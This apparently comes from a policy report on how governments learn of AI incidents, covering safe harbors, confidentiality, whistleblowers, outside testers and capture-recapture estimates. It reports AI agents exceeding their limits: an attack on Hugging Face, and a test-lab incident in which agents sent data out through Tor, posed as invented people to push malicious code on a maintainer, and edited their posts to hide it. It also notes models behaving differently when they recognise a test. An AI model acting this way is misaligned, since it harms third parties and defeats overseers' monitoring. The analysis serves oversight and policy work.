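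A safe harbor may not cut costs that far, because the government controls only some of them. Officials can waive their own fines, but they cannot stop customers from leaving, and they usually cannot stop victims from suing unless the legislature changes the law. If $30 million of the $50 million came from lost business, even complete immunity from fines and lawsuits would leave p at 59%.

The best evidence on how companies respond to a safe harbor comes from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has offered one since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and those found through monitoring the law already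 required. A company also has to report the problem before the government or a member of the public would have found it anyway.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), the business and law scholars Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that plants were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if state law gave them immunity for the violations they reported. Enforcement and immunity both seem to matter, since enforcement makes discovery seem more likely and immunity reduces the penalties for disclosing.

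Their next study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), found that plants that had disclosed violations went on to commit fewer violations and have fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than similar plants. Regulators had also begun to inspect the disclosing plants less often, and the improvement suggests that this was justified. But the plants chose to disclose, and managers who had already decided to clean up may have been the most willing to do so. In that case, the policy identified companies that would have improved anyway.

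*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations, however, were mostly minor, often failures to keep records or file paperwork. An AI agency could likewise receive many reports of agents that dodged a download limit and few of agents that took over a server. Officials would need to look at how serious the reported incidents were, because a rising total could easily mislead them.

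The EPA could also use permits, inspectors and emissions data to check what companies told it. An AI agency that offered the same penalty discount without any of these would be copying only part of the EPA's approach.

### NASA's system for pilots

Aviation's confidential reporting system began after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

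The FAA set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA had the technical knowledge to understand them and no power to punish anyone.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then remove anything that could identify the person, return a slip that proves the date of filing, and add the report to a public database. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, the pilot can avoid a fine or suspension by showing the slip. This works only if the violation was unintentional, the pilot filed within 10 days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still record that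 the pilot broke a rule.

TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* puts the total at more than a million reports, with no breach of a reporter's confidentiality. It contrasts this with SAFE, the coalition's framework for AI incidents, which calls for very detailed evidence but offers neither immunity nor a neutral body to hold the reports.

NASA's system would be hard to copy for AI because it protects individuals, not airlines. A pilot fears losing a license that the government controls, so a government promise of immunity removes most of the danger. An engineer at an AI company mainly fears losing their job at the company, which has the most to lose from the report, and a regulator's promise does little to prevent that.

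Anonymity would also be difficult. Thousands of pilots fly similar planes on similar routes, so NASA can make a report useful without revealing who wrote it. With only a handful of frontier developers, a detailed account of an agent escaping from a test would often identify the company. A neutral body could still be useful for near misses, which embarrass companies less, and it could pass warnings between developers that do not trust one another. But it could not tell the government how often incidents happen. People choose whether to report to NASA, so even a million reports cannot show how common a mistake is.

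### The argument over leniency in 2026

American officials changed their position on leniency several times in 2026. In March, a White House policy document urged Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The administration sounded much tougher by September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI companies liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

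Bessent repeated the point on CNBC the following week. He said people at the companies were warning of a 10% chance of human extinction while the companies asked the government to remove their liability. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as calling that "good business for them, bad business for the American people". Bessent also said OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

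Some companies have sought protection from liability. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Under the bill as introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. This is a poor way to encourage incident reports because a developer would keep its protection whether it reported an incident or hid it, much like the discount given to every company, which left the threshold at 96%. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a more demanding bargain, in which companies earn immunity by accepting outside audits and disclosing their practices.

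The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants tight limits on advanced AI, took the opposite position. The model bill it described in July (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would make frontier developers pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause, even if the victims could not prove a defect. Heavier liability gives companies a stronger reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes disclosure more expensive. If D rose from $50 million to $500 million while California's fine stayed at $1 million, p would have to reach 99.8%. This matters more for the smaller failures that come before a catastrophe than for the catastrophe itself, which would be almost impossible to hide. Anyone who favors strict liability should therefore also want much larger penalties for concealment.

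In September, GovAI proposed a middle course that combines mandatory reporting and independent investigations of serious incidents with a pilot of safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot is sensible because nobody has tested a safe harbor on AI developers, and the EPA's experience may not apply to them.

In October the administration was still threatening companies. The White House's Super Intelligence Force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as having embraced legal liability to enforce AI safety.

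At a closed White House meeting on November 12, task force officials advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI developers would report serious security incidents. They argued that the agencies' old standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing vital information. An official who asked for anonymity gave this account, which appeared in the Chinese financial outlet 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026).

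Reuters, relying on a statement from an administration spokesperson, gave a narrower account of the same meeting. In its story, carried by The Express Tribune as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, were the ones that would report without fear of legal consequences. The story mentioned AI developers only in connection with national standards for reporting. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) noted that the task force had discussed possible approaches but adopted no new rule or legal protection.

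A bank that reports an attack by an AI agent is a victim, and the public loses little if regulators excuse a weakness in its defenses. But the agent's developer may have caused the attack, and leniency could weaken its reasons to control its models. Leniency for developers therefore needs stricter conditions.

In early December the administration prepared a presidential memorandum that could cover both. Citing Bloomberg, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) reported that it tells agencies to review their policies so they can limit the liability of people and companies that voluntarily report security flaws or incidents, including incidents that no law requires anyone to disclose. Companies would remain responsible for cleaning up and preventing a recurrence. Agencies have 12 months to act, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026). *White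 House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) attributed the memorandum to the government's worry that it knows too little about growing threats.

The memorandum builds on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical details of threats with one another or with the government. That law was due to expire on December 11 unless Congress extended it again. If it lapsed, federal agencies could still promise to restrain their own enforcement, but companies would lose a protection that courts must respect.

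Federal restraint alone would probably have a small effect on AI developers. Suppose that federal penalties made up $5 million of the $50 million cost of disclosure, and agencies waived them all. The developer would then report only if p exceeded 88%. State attorneys general, foreign regulators and private victims could still act on the report.

A well-designed safe harbor is compatible with Bessent's refusal, because he objected to freeing companies from responsibility for the harm they cause. A government can insist that OpenAI compensate Hugging Face in full and still promise a smaller fine to a developer that reports an attack within two days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) allows for this approach, since it rejects only a blanket safe harbor for severe harms. The EPA's exclusions for serious harm and repeat violations would be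 a good starting point, and lawmakers should add one for companies that destroyed or falsified records.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, includes a different incentive that doesn't depend on forgiving companies. Developers that joined a voluntary reporting scheme would pay money in advance and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. The government would already hold the money, so it would not have to win a lawsuit to collect it. But someone would have to judge good faith, and a developer that hid everything would look the same as one that had nothing to report.

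### Secret reports and the agencies that receive them

Much of the harm companies face from disclosure comes from publicity, which waiving fines doesn't prevent, so governments often promise to keep reports confidential. SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports and developers' assessments of internal-use risks from California's public records law. New York's RAISE Act has a similar exemption, and PolicyRisk notes that Moran's federal bill would also protect reports from public disclosure.

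There are good reasons to keep reports confidential. A detailed report may describe a security flaw that other developers have not fixed, or contain private conversations and trade secrets. Companies that expect their reports to be published will also let lawyers write them. In 1992 a US federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold safety reports that INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, had given it voluntarily, partly because INPO might stop providing them if they were published.

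Confidentiality also protects the agency from scrutiny. If a developer reports a serious incident and officials do nothing, the public cannot find out from the report, because nobody outside the government may read it. In the terms of Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, the company has been open with a forum that can question it, but no one oversees the agency acting as that forum.

For about two decades, the Food and Drug Administration let manufacturers of certain medical devices report familiar kinds of injury and malfunction in summary form, to an internal database separate from the public one. This saved time for staff who already knew about these problems, but it left doctors and patients unaware of them. In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that the internal database had received nearly 10,000 reports of harm or malfunction involving surgical staplers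 in 2016, while the public one had received 84, less than 1% of the total. The agency ended the program in 2019 and released records of 5.7 million incidents.

Confidential self-reports helped an airline and the FAA conceal a danger. The agency lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing their own violations, and keeps the disclosures confidential. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the program to disclose that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 planes. The rules required Southwest to stop the violation at once, but an FAA supervisor allowed the planes to keep carrying passengers for several more days, and some turned out to have cracks. The public learned of this a year later because two FAA inspectors had gone to Congress. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the local FAA office had become too close to the airline and had accepted repeated disclosures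 without making sure that Southwest fixed the underlying problem.

The federal government's AI testing is already more secretive than either of these programs. In August 2026, an official told CBS News that the administration had completed its framework for examining powerful new models before release (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In November, The Information reported that the administration would not release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Companies might reasonably want their test results kept private, but the framework describes what the government does. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether officials test for the failures that caused the year's incidents, or what they do when a model fails.

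The secrecy is more worrying because the testers may not be fully independent. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (Associated Press, via PBS News, 2026). If political officials overruled a technical finding about a favored company's model, the record of the disagreement would probably be as hard to obtain as the framework.

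California has a partial remedy. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with companies' names removed. Because the law defines an incident narrowly, the first summary may cover only one or two cases, or none. With so few developers, staff may also have to make the descriptions very vague so readers can't guess which company was involved.

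Lawmakers could protect most of what companies worry about disclosing by making confidentiality temporary. For example, a report could stay confidential until the developer had fixed the flaw, and then be published without trade secrets or users' personal details. Lawmakers could also give the legislature's auditors access to the complete file from the start. The agency's own conduct doesn't need to be confidential, because officials could publish when each report arrived, how long they took to reply, and whether they inspected anything without revealing anything about the company's technology.

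## Hearing of incidents from someone other than the company

A government needs independent channels, which are sources of information that an AI company does not control. It needs them to learn of incidents the company has missed or kept quiet, and to check the reports the company files. Some exist already, such as victims with their own computer logs and employees willing to talk. Others, such as a government testing laboratory, take years to build.

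### Victims and the systems that agents attack

An organization that an AI agent breaks into has records that the agent's developer can't edit or withhold. Hugging Face used its own records to detect the July attack and report it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

Few victims are well equipped to trace an incident to an AI model. The Philadelphia police had a false homicide tip in their spam folder and learned what it was only when Anthropic told them. A victim typically sees an odd form, a strange login or a suspicious piece of code, and has no reason to connect it with a particular company's model. Some victims who do make the connection may keep quiet, because a break-in is embarrassing or because they buy services from the developer.

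California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. But the law defines these incidents narrowly for both groups, so a business that only lost data to an AI agent would have no reportable incident. A more useful public channel would take reports from people who do not know what attacked them. Staff could then check whether complaints from unrelated victims share an account name or server address, which no single victim can do.

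### Users, families and doctors

A chatbot user has the whole conversation and can show it to anyone. In the United States, users can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, which takes consumer complaints about any product. WIRED obtained the complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, about 200 by August 2025, and reported on them in *People Who Say They're Experiencing AI Psychosis Beg the FTC for Help* (2025). Many were about ordinary matters such as subscriptions, but seven alleged that the chatbot had brought on severe delusions, paranoia or a spiritual crisis.

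Two months later, OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two numbers measure different things, since most of those users may have been ill already, but a complaint line that has received seven cases in almost three years is clearly missing nearly all of whatever harm exists. People with delusions rarely complain about a chatbot that agrees with them. Their relatives can see the change in them but often can't see the conversation, and few people think of contacting a consumer protection agency when someone they love is in hospital.

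Doctors see some of these patients. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata said in August 2025 that he had treated 12 people that year whose psychosis was linked to heavy chatbot use. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it suggested bromide without a specific health warning.

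A clinician working alone can usually confirm the injury, but has to rely on the patient's memory for the chatbot's part in it. Doctors also have no standard place to record that a chatbot was involved, so a health authority cannot search hospital records for similar cases. Adding a question about chatbot use to psychiatric admissions and coroners' inquiries would take little effort. It would produce a list of cases that no AI company had selected, though it would not prove that a chatbot caused any of them.

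### Businesses that run the model

A bank or hospital that builds a service on another company's model is well placed to notice failures because it knows what happened to its customers or patients afterwards. The developer sees only the text going in and out of the model. Some business contracts forbid the developer to keep that text, which leaves the bank or hospital with the only record.

American reporting laws for frontier AI mostly ignore the businesses that use the models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a policy memo on New York's RAISE Act, argues that reporting should extend along the whole supply chain, from the developer to whoever uses the model. The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this by requiring organizations that use high-risk systems to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents.

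However, a business has its own reasons to stay silent. It chose the model and may have set it up badly, and customers will probably sue the business first. It may also treat the model's misconduct as an ordinary software bug and fix it without reporting it.

Governments are large customers of AI companies and can collect incident reports from their own staff without asking the developers. In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a program for reporting, tracking and analyzing AI incidents inside the Defense Department. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the proposal includes protected disclosures but leaves other details vague. The program would show officials how models fail in military work, though much of the information would probably stay classified.

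### Researchers who search and test

Independent researchers uncovered the agents' activity on the German programming wiki and on RubyGems. Such research does not need the developer's permission, but it depends on agents leaving public traces and on somebody having the time to look for them. It also tends to produce suspicion rather than proof. Merken and Scarcella describe the incidents that researchers found after the Hugging Face attack as "alleged to involve OpenAI-linked agents", and the researchers could hardly have established more without the company's records.

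Testing a product gives firmer results, because the tester chooses the questions and can check the answers against the truth. Questions about voting suit this well because every state publishes its deadlines and rules. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on the practical details of voting. NPR reported that November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, that 14% of the chatbots' answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

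Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the ordinary website. Outside testers often face this objection, because the developer interface lets them ask thousands of questions cheaply but differs slightly from what the public uses. They can answer it as the nonprofit did, by repeating a sample of the questions on the public product. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the test seems to have had some effect.

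Other tests that year had different results. The States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* found that factual errors by ChatGPT and Google's AI had fallen to zero, but that they sent voters to authoritative election information less than half the time. An answer that leaves out a registration deadline might count as an error in one study and as incomplete in another. To track the error rate from one election to the next, a regulator would have to set the questions and the marking scheme in advance.

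None of these tests can show how many people received a wrong answer and lost their vote as a result. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test of six models, notes that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, but that surveys find only a small share of voters knowingly use them for political information. Outside testers can measure how chatbots answer questions about polling places, but not how often users ask them, which the companies know.

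### Journalists and incident databases

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, told Bloomberg Government, "Typically, the government learns about AI failures when the media writes about them" (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). That was still often true in 2026. The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, and Reuters was first to report on the German wiki.

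Journalists can protect a source's identity and publish what a company would prefer to keep private, but they rely heavily on the other channels because they need an employee, a victim, a researcher or a court file as a source. They also choose stories that readers will find interesting, so they are more likely to cover deaths and strange behavior than a dull fault that affects a million people slightly.

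Incident databases collect these stories. The best known are the AI Incident Database, an open project launched by the safety researcher Sean McGregor, and one maintained by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's database showed almost 50% more incidents in October 2025 than in April, according to Bloomberg Government. That could mean that AI was failing more often, that more people were using it, or that newspapers were reporting more of its failures. McGregor said that people trust aviation because the government knows "on a per mile basis how safe it is to fly". A count of news stories can't provide a similar rate for AI because it doesn't measure how much AI is used.

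The databases are more useful for finding patterns. An official who hears that an AI agent bought something without permission can look up whether this has happened before and which company's model was involved. The databases don't help with incidents that no journalist heard about.

The Future Society wants a federal database that companies would report to directly. They would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and could choose to report near misses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that sweeping requirements would burden companies and collect a lot of useless information, and that reports could invite lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that taking part would reduce a company's legal risk, because the company could show a court that it had acted diligently. That holds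 only if the company acted on what it learned, since otherwise its report would be evidence that it had known of the danger.

A federal database of this kind would have better information than a collection of news stories, but it would no longer be independent. Each entry should record who reported the incident first, so that officials can still separate what companies told them from what they learned elsewhere.

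### Employees

Employees are often outsiders' only source of information about accidents confined to the company's computers. They can also reveal decisions that leave no trace in any victim's logs, such as an executive's choice not to file a report. But an employee may know little about what other teams are doing, as OpenAI's experience with the agents' message board showed.

Speaking up can cost employees a lot of money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements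 were silencing them. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

SB 53 was partly a response to this problem. It requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what the company has done. It also forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who warn the authorities, but protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

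The people left out matter for incident reporting because developers often hire outside contractors to red-team their models, and an engineer on a product team may be the first to see an agent do something odd. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, so the engineer would probably be protected in telling the attorney general that the company had hidden a reportable incident. Warning about an incident that SB 53 does not require anyone to report is riskier. For example, if an OpenAI engineer had told the state in June about the agents' message board, the report would not have described a clear breach of the law or, based on what anyone knew then, a danger of more than 50 deaths.

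| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act |
| New York's general labor law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A public body or a supervisor |
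| EU whistleblower rules | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act | The AI Office or a national authority, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or someone in the company with power to act |

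New York's broader wording gives its attorney general an advantage. In September 2026 the office urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through its secure portal, which allows anonymous reports (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). But most frontier developers are headquartered in California, and it is doubtful that New York's labor law would help someone who works in San Francisco.

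The European Commission's AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. An American engineer can also use the inbox, but would struggle to enforce those protections against an American employer.

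The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close much of the American gap. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, take the case to a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days, and win reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the bill's standard of a "substantial and specific danger" to California's catastrophic threshold, and note that federal law has used it for decades to protect government employees. However, the bill does not protect workers who go to journalists. Read strictly, it also covers only a company's failure to respond to a danger, so an employee who reported a danger on the day it appeared might have to show that the company had already failed to respond.

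The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is not yet law. The U.S. Senate record shows that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, and that it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. As of June 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no further action. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which gives them a better chance because Congress passes that bill every year. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defense bill's contents in early December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

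Even a strong law against retaliation helps workers only after they have been harmed, and they have to show why the company acted. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone could prove retaliation in a case like this, and that everyone still at the company can see this. Reporting anonymously avoids the problem unless so few people knew about the incident that the company can work out who reported it.

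### Government testers

On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests powerful models, caught AI models misbehaving in its own laboratory. AISI was running agents on a simulated computer network, where they had to find a piece of protected data. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access to measure their full capabilities.

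AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testing team was reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It had researched the project's volunteer maintainers and posed as several invented people to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

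AISI did not need a company to report any of this, because it had the complete transcripts. It could also count the runs in which nothing went wrong, which victims and journalists almost never can. Across 122 runs of seven models, there were 19 unauthorized actions, in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The comparison is rough because the runs were not fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

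AISI could also rerun the experiment. For its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although it frequently described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. The METR team had no chance to do this after the Hugging Face attack.

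The case is less reassuring about monitoring. The unauthorized actions began on July 25, and nobody noticed for three days, until a general security tool happened to flag Tor. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. It had also misconfigured some tasks, which made them falsely appear impossible to complete within the rules, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI ran the test, so its account is a self-report by a public authority. It says it intends to have METR review the incident independently, as it should.

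A testing body also sees only the models it can obtain, in the situations it thinks to create. AISI could not learn from its tests what Mythos 5 was doing inside Anthropic that week, or what ordinary users were asking it. Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. The newer Claude models that AISI tested in October attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

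### Models that anyone can download

Most reporting laws assume that a developer can monitor how its model is used. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer receives no information about its use. Matias and Zhang observe that such models make it hard for developers to see incidents at all. A developer that files no reports about a downloadable model may be honest and simply know no more about incidents than the government does.

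In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running locally, could drive a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. Their view is reasonable as far as reporting is concerned, because the Hugging Face investigation ended when OpenAI found its own agents in its records. If the attacker had been a freely downloadable model, no company would have had those records, and the source might still be unknown.

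For incidents involving downloadable models, the remaining sources are victims and the businesses between them and the developer. Victims' logs matter more in these cases, and so do companies that rent out computing power, which can at least connect an attack with a customer's account. Websites that distribute models can count downloads and warn users of a flaw, but they can't see how the models are used afterwards. Requiring businesses that deploy these models to report incidents would fill part of the reporting gap, though a criminal running one at home will not comply.

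Only testing becomes easier. A government laboratory can download the model like anyone else, without negotiating for access, and can try removing its safeguards, as attackers would. AISI did something similar in October with downloadable models of proteins. It found that leaving dangerous material out of their training data worked as a safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

### Estimating what every channel missed

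An authority with two separate lists of incidents can estimate how many incidents appear on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and count how many are marked.

Suppose that in one year a company reports 40 incidents and outsiders find 30, and that 12 appear on both lists. The company has therefore reported 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If it reported the same share of all incidents, its 40 reports are 40% of the total, and the total is 100. In general,

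estimated total = (company's list × outsiders' list) / incidents on both = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so neither the company nor the outsiders saw the other 42. With lists this short, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130, but even the lower end is well above the 40 incidents the company reported.

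Comparing the two lists works only if they are independent, meaning that an incident's appearance on one makes it neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. AI companies may easily violate this assumption, because a company that mainly reports incidents that are already public will seem to have reported everything.

| How the company reports | Incidents on both lists | Estimated total |
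|---|---|---|
| Independently of what outsiders find | 12 | 100 |
| Mainly what outsiders already know | 30 | 40 |
| Mainly internal accidents that outsiders rarely see | 4 | 300 |

In the second row, the company's 40 reports include all 30 of the outsiders' incidents, so the formula puts the total at 40 and reporting looks complete. The real total could still be 100, with 60 incidents undisclosed by anyone. A regulator who trusted the estimate would reward the underreporting it should catch. The estimate in the third row is too high, which could make a fairly candid company look secretive.

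Dates help to expose the second problem. Suppose that 25 of the 30 shared incidents reached the authority only after outsiders had published them. Removing those 25 leaves 15 incidents on the company's list, five of which are also on the outsiders' list, and raises the estimate from 40 to 15 × 30 / 5 = 90. That figure may be somewhat too high, since the company might have reported a few of the 25 anyway, but the size of the increase is a strong sign that the company was reporting incidents because they were already public.

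Differences in severity can bias the estimate in a similar way, because everyone is more likely to notice a serious incident. Suppose there are 25 serious incidents, of which the company reports 20 and outsiders find 15, with 12 on both lists. There are also 75 minor incidents, of which the company reports 20 and outsiders find 15, with only four on both lists. If an official pools the lists, the formula gives 40 × 30 / 16 = 75, a quarter below the true total of 100. The formula gives the correct figures, 25 and 75, when applied to each group separately. Officials should therefore separate incidents by severity before making estimates, if they have enough incidents to do so.

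Officials also have to recognize when two reports describe the same event, which is hard when a victim knows the time of an attack and the company knows only which test was running. If officials missed four of the 12 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150. The method also can't count incidents that one of the lists could never have included. Outsiders have almost no chance of finding out when agents take over a developer's own server, for example, so the estimate covers only incidents that someone outside might have noticed.

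In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006) applied the method to a government reporting system. They matched the injuries and illnesses that Michigan employers had reported to the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics between 1999 and 2001, by company and person, with other records, including workers' compensation claims. Matching alone showed that the national system had missed 61% of the known cases. Capture-recapture raised the figure to as much as 68%. At that upper estimate, out of every 100 cases, the national system had about 32, other records supplied another 50, and about 18 appeared nowhere. The lists were probably not independent, since an injury that an employer records is also more likely to lead to a claim, and that would make even 68% too low.

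Nobody outside government could repeat this for frontier AI, because California and New York keep companies' incident reports confidential. The agencies that receive the reports would have to keep a separate list of incidents from victims, researchers, employees and the press, and match the two themselves. Under SB 53's current definition of an incident, they may receive too few reports to estimate anything. With a wider definition, they could publish the size of each list and the number of incidents on both without identifying any incident.

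## Auditors, inspectors and investigators the company does not control

A complaint from a victim or a tip from an employee can alert officials to an incident, but it seldom explains what happened inside the company. Finding that out requires examining the company's records, which auditors do at regular intervals, inspectors do with legal authority, and investigators do after an accident. None of them work for the company, but they may still depend on it for fees, access or permission to publish.

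### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors independent comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit, in which an auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sends the results to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The formal safeguards were strict. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

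Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for these audits. They chose about half at random and changed the rules for them for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
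- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

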